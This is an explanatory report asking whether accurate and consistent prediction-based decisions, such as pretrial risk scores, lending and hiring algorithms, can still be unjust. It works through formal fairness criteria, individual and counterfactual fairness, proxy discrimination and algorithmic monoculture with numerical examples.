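# Can an accurate and consistent algorithmic decision still be unjust? What formal fairness criteria capture and what they miss

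## What do accuracy, consistency and fairness mean when a decision rests on a prediction?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions that rest on statistical predictions treat people fairly. Courts use such predictions to decide whom to hold before trial, banks to decide whom to lend to, employers to decide whom to hire, and welfare offices to decide which claims to investigate. In each case someone has to act without knowing a fact that matters to the decision. A bank does not know whether an applicant will repay, so it uses a formula that estimates how likely repayment is from the records of earlier borrowers. The field draws on computer science, philosophy and law, and much of its work concerns whether such a decision can be accurate, apply the same rule to everyone, and still be unjust.

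The modern literature grew rapidly after a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants using a questionnaire about earlier arrests, friends, work and housing. US courts use the scores in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, which makes the tool, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Other researchers added that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, whatever their race. The two sides were applying different standards of fairness, as Hedden (2021) points out in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, so both could have their figures right.

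### From a prediction to a decision

In some US courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant until trial or keep them in jail has a score from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), lists the nine factors behind the score, including age at arrest, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. The tool assigns points for each factor and converts them into two scales from 1 to 6, one for the likelihood of missing a hearing and one for the likelihood of a new arrest, plus a flag for a new violent arrest. These recorded outcomes are the tool's target variables, the things it predicts. They may differ from what the judge cares about, because an arrest is not the same as a crime.

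A risk score does not by itself determine a decision. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* asks each jurisdiction to write its own policy, a grid that matches pairs of scores to levels of supervision. The grid does not cover detention, which is a legal matter for a judge to settle at a hearing, and it applies only once the judge has chosen release. The sensible decision can also differ from the one the score suggests. Someone with no criminal history who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, so many jurisdictions advise judges to consider stricter conditions in such cases, whatever the score.

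A simplified version of the case consists of a prediction, a threshold and a decision. The prediction is a risk score from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that the defendant is a "positive". A positive is a person who has the predicted outcome, which here means that the police would arrest them again before trial if the judge released them. Everyone else is a "negative". The threshold is the score above which the court flags a person. The decision is what the court does to the people it flags, which here is to detain them.

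Where to put the threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let F be the harm of detaining a negative and M the harm of releasing a positive, and count correct decisions as harmless. Detaining a person with score s then has an expected harm of (1 − s) × F, and releasing them has an expected harm of s × M. Detention is the less harmful choice when s is greater than F / (F + M). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is one half, which also produces the fewest mistakes. If a wrongful detention is three times as bad as a wrongful release, the threshold rises to 0.75, and a defendant who scores 0.7 is released. If a wrongful release is five times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.17, and a defendant who scores 0.2 is detained. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that the best rule for given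 harms is usually a threshold on the risk score, and that the threshold moves when the harms change. Data about defendants cannot supply F and M, so somebody has to judge how bad each mistake is.

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) argue in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* that only the whole decision system can be fair or unfair, because a prediction that changes nothing in anyone's life cannot wrong them. They also separate prediction from decision for a practical reason. The people who build a model often work in a different department or company from the people who act on it, and they aim for accuracy while the decision-makers pursue their own organisation's goals. Hedden, by contrast, calls algorithms themselves fair or unfair, and thinks a perfectly fair algorithm can be put to nefarious use. The disagreement matters less than it may seem, because on either view a person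 who objects to a detention has to examine the score, the threshold and how the score is used.

### A worked example

Suppose a court scores 100 defendants from group A and 100 from group B. The score takes only two values, and the court detains everyone who scores 0.7.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.7 (flagged, detained) | 60 people: 42 positives, 18 negatives | 20 people: 14 positives, 6 negatives |
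| Score 0.2 (released) | 40 people: 8 positives, 32 negatives | 80 people: 16 positives, 64 negatives |
| All | 50 positives, 50 negatives | 30 positives, 70 negatives |

Every quantity in the debate comes from dividing one of these counts by another.

| Quantity | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Of the whole group, the share who are positives | 50/100 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% |
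| Share flagged | Of the whole group, the share whom the court flags | 60/100 = 60% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Accuracy | Of the whole group, the share whom the court sorts correctly | 74/100 = 74% | 78/100 = 78% |
| Positive predictive value | Of the flagged, the share who are positives | 42/60 = 70% | 14/20 = 70% |
| False positive rate | Of the negatives, the share whom the court flags | 18/50 = 36% | 6/70 = 8.6% |
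| False negative rate | Of the positives, the share whom the court does not flag | 8/50 = 16% | 16/30 = 53% |

A defender of the court can point to the fourth row, where a flag is equally good evidence in both groups because 70% of the people jailed in each would have been arrested again. A critic can point to the fifth row, where people who would not have been arrested again are about four times as likely to be jailed if they belong to group A. The rate in the last row is higher for group B, since the court releases more than half of the people in that group who would have been arrested again and only 16% of those in group A.

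The false positive rate is the share of negatives who are flagged. It is easy to confuse with the share of flagged people who turn out to be negatives, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines it. That definition would give 18/60 in group A and 6/20 in group B, which is 30% in both, and would hide the disparity that ProPublica complained about.

Some of the disparity is already present in the scores before anyone applies a threshold. The average score among negatives is 0.38 in group A and 0.24 in group B. Among positives, it is 0.62 in group A and 0.43 in group B.

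The example also assumes knowledge that no real court has. A court cannot observe whether the people it detains would have stayed out of trouble if released, so it cannot tell which 18 of group A's detainees are the negatives. Carnegie Mellon University's *Algorithmic Fairness (Lecture 15)* (2021), a set of teaching notes built around pretrial detention, warns that false positive rates may be very hard to know for this reason.

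Who has cause to complain depends on what the decision does to people, even if every number stays the same. In an example that the Stanford entry takes from the legal literature, officials use a risk score to decide who gets helpful services rather than who goes to jail. The 18 flagged negatives in group A would then receive help they did not need, and few of them would object. The 16 positives in group B who scored too low to get help would have cause to complain.

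In the table, accuracy is the share of people whom the court sorts correctly, which can make a useless rule look good. A court that released everybody would be right about 120 of the 200 defendants, and about 70% of group B, without looking at any files. A score can also be accurate in the sense that it matches observed frequencies, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are positives. Such a score can still be wrong about a particular person, as it is for 18 of the 60 people in group A who score 0.7. Barocas and colleagues caution against reading the score as an individual's probability, because it describes the set of people who share it.

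### The main fairness criteria

Researchers have turned intuitions about fair treatment into dozens of formal criteria. Hedden counts eleven natural ones that compare predictions with outcomes, three for risk scores and eight for yes-or-no predictions. The same criterion often has three or four names, and Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology". Most of the criteria fall into five families.

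| Idea | Usual name | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score means the same in every group | Calibration within groups, or "calibration" | In each group, of the people with score s, a share s are positives | Met: 70% and 20% in both groups |
| Mistakes are equally frequent in every group | Equal error rates; also "equalized odds" or "separation" | The false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same in every group | Not met |
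| The same share of every group is flagged | Statistical parity; also "demographic parity" or "independence" | The share flagged is the same in every group | Not met: 60% and 20% |
| Similar people get similar results | Individual fairness | People who are similar for the task get similar results | Depends on what counts as similar |
| Group membership plays no part | "Unawareness" or "anti-classification" | The rule does not take group membership as an input | The threshold ignores it; the counts cannot show whether the score does |

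Calibration is meant to ensure that a judge who reads a score of "0.7" can tell how worried to be without knowing which group the defendant comes from. Equal error rates reflect the idea that people who behave alike should fare alike, whichever group they belong to. Statistical parity suits cases where every group has an equal claim to some benefit. Many writers reject it, however, because even a perfectly accurate predictor would violate it where base rates differ.

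Equal positive predictive value is closely related to calibration, but one can hold without the other. Both hold in the example only because everyone above the threshold has the same score. If the flagged people in one group scored 0.9 and those in the other scored 0.7, a perfectly calibrated score would give positive predictive values of 90% and 70%.

An outsider can check the first three families from the scores, decisions and outcomes, without seeing how the model works. Hedden considers this an advantage because many models are trade secrets. Checking the last two requires either a standard of similarity or a look at what goes into the model. The first two families cannot both be satisfied when base rates differ, except in special cases.

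None of the criteria is the same as accuracy. With the scores in the example, no rule sorts more of the 200 people correctly than the court's, yet the court's rule fails two of the five criteria. A rule that nobody would defend can also meet several of them. The Carnegie Mellon notes describe a judge who learns nothing about the defendants, rolls a twenty-sided die for each one and detains only those who get a 1. Every group then has a false positive rate of 5%, a false negative rate of 95% and the same share in jail, so equal error rates and statistical parity both hold.

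### Comparative and non-comparative complaints

A distinction that the philosopher Joel Feinberg drew in 1974 helps to sort the objections to such decisions. What a person is due sometimes depends on what others get or can claim, and sometimes does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* illustrates this with a pie. To know how large a slice John should have, one normally needs to know how many other people have a claim to the pie. But if somebody has already promised John all of it, the number of other people is irrelevant.

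One of the 18 wrongly detained defendants in group A could make either kind of complaint. Her comparative complaint is that the court treats people like her worse than others, since it jails 36 of every 100 negatives in her group and fewer than 9 of every 100 in group B. Her non-comparative complaint, which would hold even if group B did not exist, is that the court owed her better treatment. She should be at home because she would have broken no law.

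Resolving one kind of complaint can make the other worse. If the court detained all 200 defendants, the false positive rate would be 100% in both groups, and the comparative complaint would no longer apply. But the court would then jail 120 people who would have done nothing if released, up from 24 under the present rule.

Criteria that require equality between groups can capture only comparative complaints, and only those that appear as a difference between the groups chosen for comparison. Calibration is a partial exception. Hedden notes that it combines two requirements, that people with the same score have the predicted outcome equally often in every group, and that this frequency match the score. The second requirement concerns accuracy, and a group could demand it without comparing itself to any other. Other non-comparative complaints in the literature are that a person is judged by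 the record of people who resemble them, that no human made the decision, or that nobody can explain it. Some philosophers would reserve the word "fairness" for comparative complaints and call the rest matters of "justice". A decision that is unjust in the ordinary sense may be open to either kind of complaint.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Consistency, the simplest of these notions, means applying a rule in the same way to every case it covers, whatever the rule says. Philosophers call this formal justice. The court in the example is fully consistent because it holds every defendant to the same threshold.

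This report examines whether accuracy and consistency are necessary but not sufficient for a just decision. The case that they are necessary is fairly strong when a prediction is the reason for the decision. A court that jails people because they are likely to be arrested again loses that reason if the score it uses does not track the likelihood of arrest. And if it jails only one of two defendants with the same record because their cases were heard on different days, it cannot justify the difference to the one in jail. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, adds that people cannot plan their lives around a rule that changes from case to case.

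Accuracy here has to mean the score's accuracy across many people, since no method is right about every individual. The claim also covers only decisions that rest on predictions. A coin toss is a just way to decide which team starts a match, though it predicts nothing, and airports screen every passenger's bags even though some passengers pose more risk than others.

The second half of the claim is more contentious. A single clear case of an accurate, consistent and unjust decision would establish it. Denying it requires showing that every sound complaint against a prediction-based decision reduces to a mistake in the prediction or an uneven use of the rule. Group A's comparative complaint seems to be neither, because the score is calibrated, the threshold is the same for everyone, and the complaint is about how the remaining mistakes are distributed. Hedden would answer that unequal error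 rates need not wrong anyone, so this example cannot settle the matter without an argument about their moral significance.

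## Does applying the same rule to everyone make a decision just?

A court that holds every defendant to the same threshold satisfies an old idea called formal justice. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a just distribution gives equal shares to equals and unequal shares to unequals, in proportion to their merit. He added that everyone agrees on this but disagrees about what merit is. He said democrats equate it with free birth, oligarchs with wealth, and aristocrats with excellence.

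In 1945 the philosopher Chaïm Perelman compared six familiar formulas for justice, including "to each the same thing" and "to each according to his needs". He concluded that supporters of all six accept one abstract rule, to treat members of the same essential category in the same way, but disagree about which categories are essential.

Requiring officials to apply the same rule to everyone doesn't specify what the rule should be, so a cruel rule can meet the requirement. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a law that bars Black people from public parks. The law is unjust, but officials could administer it justly in one sense, by punishing only people who had broken it and only after a fair trial. A rule can also burden a group without naming it. The novelist Anatole France mocked the "majestic equality" of a law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under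 bridges. Hart still saw "the germ at least of justice" in applying a general rule, since an official who sticks to one cannot act on prejudice or whim.

### Who counts as alike?

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in 1982 that the principle of treating like cases alike is empty. Any two people are alike in some respects and different in others, so "alike" has to mean alike in the respects that matter for the treatment. Identifying those respects requires a standard for who is owed what, and anyone who has that standard can apply it directly. If the law grants housing benefit to everyone below a certain income, an official who refuses an eligible claimant has broken that law, and we can see this without comparing her with other claimants. Westen concluded that lawyers should give up the language of equality because it adds nothing and causes confusion.

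Kent Greenawalt, another legal scholar, replied with a case about identical twins with the same background who are equally to blame for a burglary. One judge gives the first twin probation. A second judge, who thinks both twins should go to prison, then has to sentence the other. Greenawalt argued that she still has some reason to choose probation. That reason cannot come from her view of what the second twin deserves, because she thinks he deserves prison. Christopher Peters agrees with Westen that the traditional formula is a tautology, but he distinguishes it from a non-tautological principle that the way one person is treated is itself a reason for treating another in a certain way.

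The case of the twins seems to show that consistency matters in itself, though perhaps not much. If the first judge had jailed a twin who deserved probation, few people would think this a good reason to jail his brother. Even when consistency is a reason to give the same sentence, the second judge cannot use it to determine whether the first sentence was right.

Westen's point about likeness applies to the dispute over COMPAS risk scores. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, both sides can claim to treat like cases alike. For ProPublica's side, two defendants are alike if they would behave the same way once released. In the earlier worked example, a defendant who would not be arrested again has a 36% chance of detention in group A and an 8.6% chance in group B, so by this standard the court treats like cases differently. For Northpointe's side, two defendants are alike if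 the evidence gives them the same score, and the court gives everyone with the same score the same result. The principle of treating like cases alike cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what makes defendants alike.

### Individual fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues gave the principle a mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They found statistical parity inadequate because a decision maker can satisfy it and still treat individuals badly. For example, a firm that expects an audit might interview the right share of minority candidates but deliberately pass over the strong ones, then cite the weak candidates' failure as a reason not to hire from that group.

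Their alternative compares people one pair at a time. It has three ingredients:

- M(x) is the set of probabilities that the decision rule gives person x, such as a 60% chance of a loan and a 40% chance of a refusal.
- d(x, y) is the distance between two people, from 0 to 1, which represents how unlike they are for the task.
- D is a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

The rule is individually fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

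D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

When there are only two possible results, D can be the difference between the two people's chances. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance of approval, the other must have between a 50% and a 70% chance. At distance 0 their chances must be identical, and at distance 1 the condition places no limit on the difference. Within these limits, the lender can choose the rule that best serves its goals, and a computer can find that rule by a standard method called linear programming. Dwork and colleagues also consider a stricter D based on ratios, under which a 1% chance and no chance are infinitely far apart, even though they differ by only 0.01 on the first measure.

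Sharp thresholds are hard to reconcile with the condition. If a court detains everyone who scores above 0.5, a defendant at 0.51 is certain to be detained and one at 0.49 is certain to be released. Because these outcomes differ as much as possible, the rule satisfies the condition only if the two nearly identical defendants count as completely unlike. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow rules that use chance, so that the probability of detention can rise gradually with the score.

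Individual fairness is also easy to satisfy in useless ways, because it limits how differently a rule may treat similar people but never requires the rule to treat dissimilar people differently. The judge in the earlier example who rolls a die for every defendant is individually fair, since everyone has the same chance of jail.

Everything else depends on d. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo apply to a university. Ana has an exam mark of 90, and Ben and Cleo each have 70. Ana and Ben both went to a school where the average is 70, while the average at Cleo's school is 50. Ana's and Ben's parents attended the university, but Cleo's did not. The university wants to give Ana a 90% chance of a place. In the first two rows of the table, a gap of 20 marks counts as a distance of 0.5.

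| What makes applicants alike | Ana and Ben | Ana and Cleo | Ben and Cleo | What the condition requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam mark | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Ben and Cleo have the same chance, at least 40% |
| Marks above the school's average | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Cleo has 90%; Ben has at least 40% |
| Whether their parents attended | 0 | 1 | 1 | Ben has 90%; Cleo may have none |

A policy that gives Ana a 90% chance of admission and the other two 40% each is fair by the first measure and unfair by the second. Under the third, the university can reject Cleo without considering her marks and still be individually fair. The scale also matters. If 20 marks counted as a distance of 1, the university could refuse both Ben and Cleo outright under the first measure. Since the mathematics is the same in every case, all of the moral judgement is in the choice of distance.

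Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that the distance should ideally reflect how alike people truly are, but in practice will be society's best approximation. They want it to be public and open to revision, and say that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. They also describe an adjustment much like the one in the second row as one rationale for affirmative action, because marks may not reveal potential that people lacked the resources to develop. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects the criterion with Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency, and lists the difficulty of defining the distance among its drawbacks.

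The choice of distance also determines how much inequality between groups the criterion permits. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest possible gap between two groups' chances of a favorable decision equals the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for that group to match the other. If the distance places two groups far apart, a rule can be individually fair and still refuse nearly everyone in one of them.

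Westen's objection therefore still applies, because the inequality has no content until someone specifies d. But to specify d, a regulator must put a number on how different Ben and Cleo are, and Cleo can then dispute that number.

### Is consistency necessary?

Aristotle thought that a judge should sometimes depart from a rule. He argued that laws are general and will go wrong in cases the lawmaker did not foresee, so a good judge corrects them. He called this equity. Some jurisdictions do something similar when they advise judges to look beyond a low PSA score if the charge is very serious. A judge who departs from the rule in this way still follows the principle behind it, because the unusual case is unlike the others.

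A judge who is free to consider relevant differences between people is also free to act on irrelevant ones. Since the 1970s the US Supreme Court has required states to limit discretion over death sentences with clear criteria, but also to let the sentencer consider each defendant as an individual. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in 1990 that calling this an "inherent tension" understated the conflict between the two requirements.

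Mercy is harder to reconcile with consistency. Suppose a governor, out of compassion, shortens the sentence of one of two equally guilty prisoners. The other prisoner still gets what he deserves, so his sentence isn't unjust in itself, but he can object that the governor treated him worse than someone just like him. If that objection is sound, the governor must show the same mercy to every similar prisoner, which turns mercy into another rule.

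Lotteries give different results to people who are alike in every relevant way. The philosopher John Broome argues that fairness requires a lottery when several people have equal claims to something indivisible, such as a donated kidney, because they should all have the same chance of getting it. Such a lottery also satisfies individual fairness, which compares people's chances, not their results. A rule can therefore be consistent in this sense and still produce very unequal results.

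The legal scholar Frederick Schauer holds that treating unlike cases alike is often desirable and is central to equality, which seems to be the opposite of Aristotle's principle. The standard example is airport security, which scans every passenger's bags regardless of risk. Most people consider this fair and would be suspicious of a policy that singled out high-risk passengers for extra checks. The Stanford entry uses this example to argue against the philosopher Benjamin Eva, who finds it intuitively unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier.

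The airport's policy is attractive largely because a scan is only a small burden on each passenger. A court could treat all risks alike only by jailing everyone or releasing everyone, and most people would object to jailing someone who poses almost no danger just to treat them the same as someone dangerous. Schauer's case shows that a decision maker may sometimes ignore real differences in risk, but it gives much less support to ignoring them when people are jailed as a result.

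### The case for consistency

These exceptions do little to weaken the usual argument for consistency. Without a common rule, a person's outcome depends on which official handles the case. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) imagine one hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces and another who hires only people who enjoy puns. They also cite a finding that, for 29% of consumers, the scores from the three US credit bureaus were 50 or more points apart. For those people, the answer to a loan application could depend on which bureau the lender consulted.

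A single rule is also easier to inspect. Auditors can run it on as many cases as they like and change one detail at a time, which they cannot do with a manager's hunch. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm ranks all the candidates, because the results trace back to one ranking. When firms use different algorithms, who ends up without a job also depends on details such as which firm hired first. Whether algorithms are less biased than officials is a separate, empirical question.

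### When every employer uses the same rule

Consistency across a whole market may create a problem that no single employer creates alone. Creel and Hellman first argue that there is usually nothing wrong with an arbitrary decision, by which they mean one based on a rule that serves the decision maker's own goals badly. Suppose a few graduates of Williams College in a lender's records happened to default, and its algorithm learned to refuse everyone who went there. In their view, the lender does not wrong a reliable applicant from Williams by refusing her, because its only failing is that it is bad at making money, and she has no right to a lender that is good at it. Creel and Hellman allow for exceptions, such as a promise to use announced criteria, or a criminal court's duty to be accurate.

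They use Westen's argument to answer the reply that the lender has at least failed to treat like cases alike. If a company wants the best widget makers and its algorithm picks Jane but misses the equally skilled Joe, it has failed to treat two like cases alike. But saying so is just another way of saying that the algorithm does its job badly.

But if every lender uses the same algorithm, the graduate cannot borrow from anyone. Creel and Hellman hold that excluding someone from an important part of life needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, and even a rule that works well may not have enough of one, since its only justification is that it serves the lenders' interests. Different algorithms trained on the same data can have the same effect. The usual fairness criteria may not detect this, because an algorithm can have equal error rates across groups while making its mistakes about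 the same few people every time.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm need not leave more people without work. If 90 firms each hire one person from 100 candidates, ten will be without work whichever algorithms the firms use. One rejection also doesn't entail the rest, because the runner-up at the first firm may be the second firm's top choice. They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms that hire in turn. If the firms share a ranking, and all six possible rankings are equally likely, a given candidate comes last in two of them and so has a one in three chance of being jobless. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 combinations, and the candidate is jobless in 12 of them, which is also a one in three chance.

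The reply is convincing about the total number of people left out if the number of places is fixed. That assumption fits jobs better than loans, because a lender that likes more applicants can often lend to more of them. The reply also leaves open whether the same people lose out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm makes this more likely, since several good algorithms may also keep ranking the same people lowest. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) models an earlier stage, the choice of whom to interview. If all firms simply follow a common score, they all make the same decision about each applicant and compete for the same people. The overall outcome can improve greatly if each firm takes the others' choices into account.

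The best evidence on real applicants comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by how they play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics used 555 models for its clients' 1,746 positions and trained each one to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database. On average, the models gave 41.8% of applications a negative result, which Bommasani and colleagues count as a rejection because employers were unlikely to look further.

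They then compared how often applicants got no recommendations with how often this would happen if each decision were independent. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got none. Four independent decisions at the average rejection rate would produce about 3%, though the study's own baseline uses the rates of the actual positions. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten, 4% (about 20) got none. That group is small, but the share with no recommendations was above the baseline for every number of applications. Very few people were assessed by the same model at two employers, so the likelier cause is that pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days and that its models weighed them in similar ways.

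Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, the rate of rejection everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to relying on one vendor. But the comparison is weaker than it looks because the invented applications were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and competent employers would tend to reject the same weak candidates even if their methods were entirely separate. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they cannot say how much of the excess is due to the shared vendor.

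Researchers had pymetrics run 939 of its applicants through 495 of its models, a test that would be impossible with human managers. Every applicant passed at least 52. The researchers also simulated people applying more widely than they really had, but only to jobs that similar applicants sought. It took 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Applicants could therefore find a model that would accept them, but doing so might take many more applications than people usually send.

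Creel and Hellman propose using randomness to address such exclusion. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. The models are equally accurate, but if every employer adopts the first, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer instead picks one of the two at random for each decision, both candidates have a chance and no employer loses accuracy. Hedden and Raghavan are sceptical of arguments for giving more people a chance, because candidates differ in merit and fairness may require that the job go to the best. Their objection does not apply to Juan and Alice, who are equally well qualified, but it has more force when one model is better than the other, because employers would then have to pass over some stronger candidates to give weaker ones a chance.

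## Is a decision fair if it ignores race and sex?

A decision meets the fairness criterion of unawareness, or blindness, if it does not use protected traits, such as race, sex and religion, which law or morality rules out as grounds for a decision. COMPAS, for example, does not use a defendant's race. Unawareness guarantees a kind of consistency, because two applicants whose files differ only in their sex must get the same score.

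### How a blind model can reproduce the same decisions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hiring algorithm, loosely based on a real one, that looks for successful software engineers. The algorithm has no record of anyone's sex, but it marks down graduates of five women's colleges because earlier graduates of those colleges did not succeed in the job.

Suppose a firm trains such a model on 500 men and 500 women who have worked for it, and that 300 of the men and 200 of the women were successful. Suppose also that among people of the same sex, nothing else in the file is related to success. The firm then scores 1,000 applicants with the same mix of traits and rejects everyone who scores below 0.5.

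| What the model uses | Scores | Men rejected | Women rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men 0.60, women 0.40 | 0 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Whether the applicant went to a women's college (50 women did) | Graduates 0.40, everyone else 0.51 | 0 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| A combination of traits that 450 women and 50 men have | With it 0.42, without it 0.58 | 50 of 500 | 450 of 500 |

The college alone affects few women. But a model with access to sports, hobbies, earlier jobs and degree subjects can combine many weak clues to an applicant's sex. The model in the last row makes the same decision as the openly sexist one for 900 of the 1,000 applicants. It rejects 50 men because their files look like women's files.

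### What makes a trait a proxy?

Banning proxies as well would require defining them, and *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, warns that the definition of a racial proxy is "far from obvious". Postcodes in lending are the usual test case. Where housing is segregated, a borrower's postcode predicts race well and also helps to predict repayment. A lender that uses postcodes may therefore turn away many of the same Black applicants as one that uses race.

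On one account, a feature is a proxy for race or sex if the two are strongly correlated. This definition is incomplete without specifying how strong the correlation must be and in which direction. For example, nearly every graduate of a women's college is a woman, but most women went elsewhere. The US Supreme Court faced a similar case in 1979, when Massachusetts favoured veterans for civil service jobs and almost all veterans were men. The court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, partly because non-veterans included both men and women. On this account, whether a postcode is a proxy for race depends on how segregated the city is, so the same lending rule could use a proxy in one city and not in another.

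On a different account, from Prince and Schwarcz (2020), proxy discrimination occurs when the use of a neutral-looking trait disproportionately harms a protected group and the trait is useful because of its link to the forbidden trait. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) gives the example of a car insurer that predicts claims from whether customers shop at a men's clothing store. The women's colleges in the worked example clearly qualify, since a firm that already knew an applicant's sex would learn nothing more from her college. On this account, proxies matter because a ban on using sex would achieve little if firms could use traits that predict success only by revealing sex.

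Postcodes correlate with income and wealth as well as race, so they would probably help to predict repayment even among borrowers of the same race. If a proxy must get all of its predictive value through the protected trait, a postcode is not a proxy for race. A looser definition could require only some of that value to come through the trait, but it would then cover many ordinary financial facts.

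The legal scholar Deborah Hellman discusses a historical account, on which a trait is a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. Postcodes count, because housing discrimination helped to determine who lives where. But the clothing store probably doesn't count, even though an insurer forbidden to price by sex could use it to do so. The account may also cover too much, because past discrimination helps to explain racial differences in income, and a lender that could not consider income would struggle to lend responsibly.

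Courts sometimes look at intention instead. In the veterans case, the Supreme Court found no evidence that Massachusetts had adopted its policy to exclude women. This test would catch a lender who chose postcodes to avoid Black borrowers, but it would miss one whose software found the same pattern without anyone intending it.

These accounts seem to capture different objections. A firm that uses attendance at a women's college to predict success is evading a ban on considering sex, whatever the history of those colleges. Someone who accepts that postcodes help predict repayment but still objects to their use in lending is more likely to object to adding to the harm of housing discrimination. Removing everything that correlates with race would address both objections, but it might leave the lender with almost no information for predicting repayment.

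### When ignoring a trait does harm

Ignoring race or sex can also hurt the group it is supposed to protect. Castro points out in *Just Machines* that women in some places reoffend less often than men, so a model that ignores sex overestimates women's risk.

Suppose 400 men and 100 women have the same criminal record, and the police would rearrest 200 of the men and 30 of the women if they were released. A model that ignores sex gives all 500 people a score of 0.46, while a model that uses sex gives the men 0.5 and the women 0.3. If the court detains everyone who scores above 0.4, it detains all 100 women under the first model, including 70 who would not have been rearrested, and none of the women under the second. The first model also fails calibration within groups, because 0.46 is too high for the women and too low for the men.

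Who gains from blindness depends on the threshold. If the court detained only people above 0.48, the blind model would release everyone, and the model that uses sex would detain all the men. A man could reasonably object to going to jail when a woman with the same record goes home, since he did not choose his sex. But he did not choose his age either, and the PSA counts that. Castro concludes that blindness is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. The worked examples support his claim that it is not sufficient. His claim that it is not necessary depends on judging the women's complaint about inflated scores to be stronger than the man's complaint.

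### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, describe a case in which leaving out race is what creates the unfairness. A car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. People of one race are more likely to drive red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. A causal diagram of the case has an arrow from each cause to its effect:

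**Race → Red car ← Aggressive driving → Accidents**

The insurer can observe race and the car but not aggression. If it ignores race and charges more for red cars, it will overcharge members of that group.

Using race can correct this, as a simple example shows. Let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, let U be a driver's aggression, and let X = A + U be how strongly the driver favours red cars. Suppose each driver's expected accident cost equals U. A group member with U = 2 has X = 3, while an equally aggressive driver outside the group has X = 2, so an insurer that prices on X alone charges the group member more. An insurer that also knows A can charge X − A, which equals U for both drivers.

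Kusner and colleagues call a decision counterfactually fair if the person would have got the same result had they belonged to a different group. Formally, for every possible result y and every other group a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Here Ŷ is the prediction, A is the protected trait, X is everything else the decision maker observes, and U stands for background factors that nobody observes. Both sides concern the same person, who in fact belongs to group a and has traits x. The left side is the chance of result y as things are, and the right side is the chance if the person's group had been a′. The calculation has three steps:

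1. Infer the background factors from the facts. For the group member with X = 3 and A = 1, aggression must be 2.
2. Change the protected trait and keep the background factors, so A becomes 0 and U stays at 2.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on the trait. X falls to 2, so a price based on X alone falls as well and the blind insurer fails the test. X − A is still 2, so the other insurer passes.

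A prediction always passes if it uses only factors that the protected trait does not affect. It can also pass using affected factors if the trait's influence cancels out, as in the insurer's case.

Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades using a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They believed that race and sex affect college grades, entrance exam scores and first-year grades, so they built a model that based its predictions on an unobserved factor, "knowledge", which they assumed to be independent of race and sex. Its typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a full model that used all the variables, including race and sex, and 0.894 for a blind model that left those two out. When they switched students' race within their causal model, the blind model's predictions changed, though less than the full model's.

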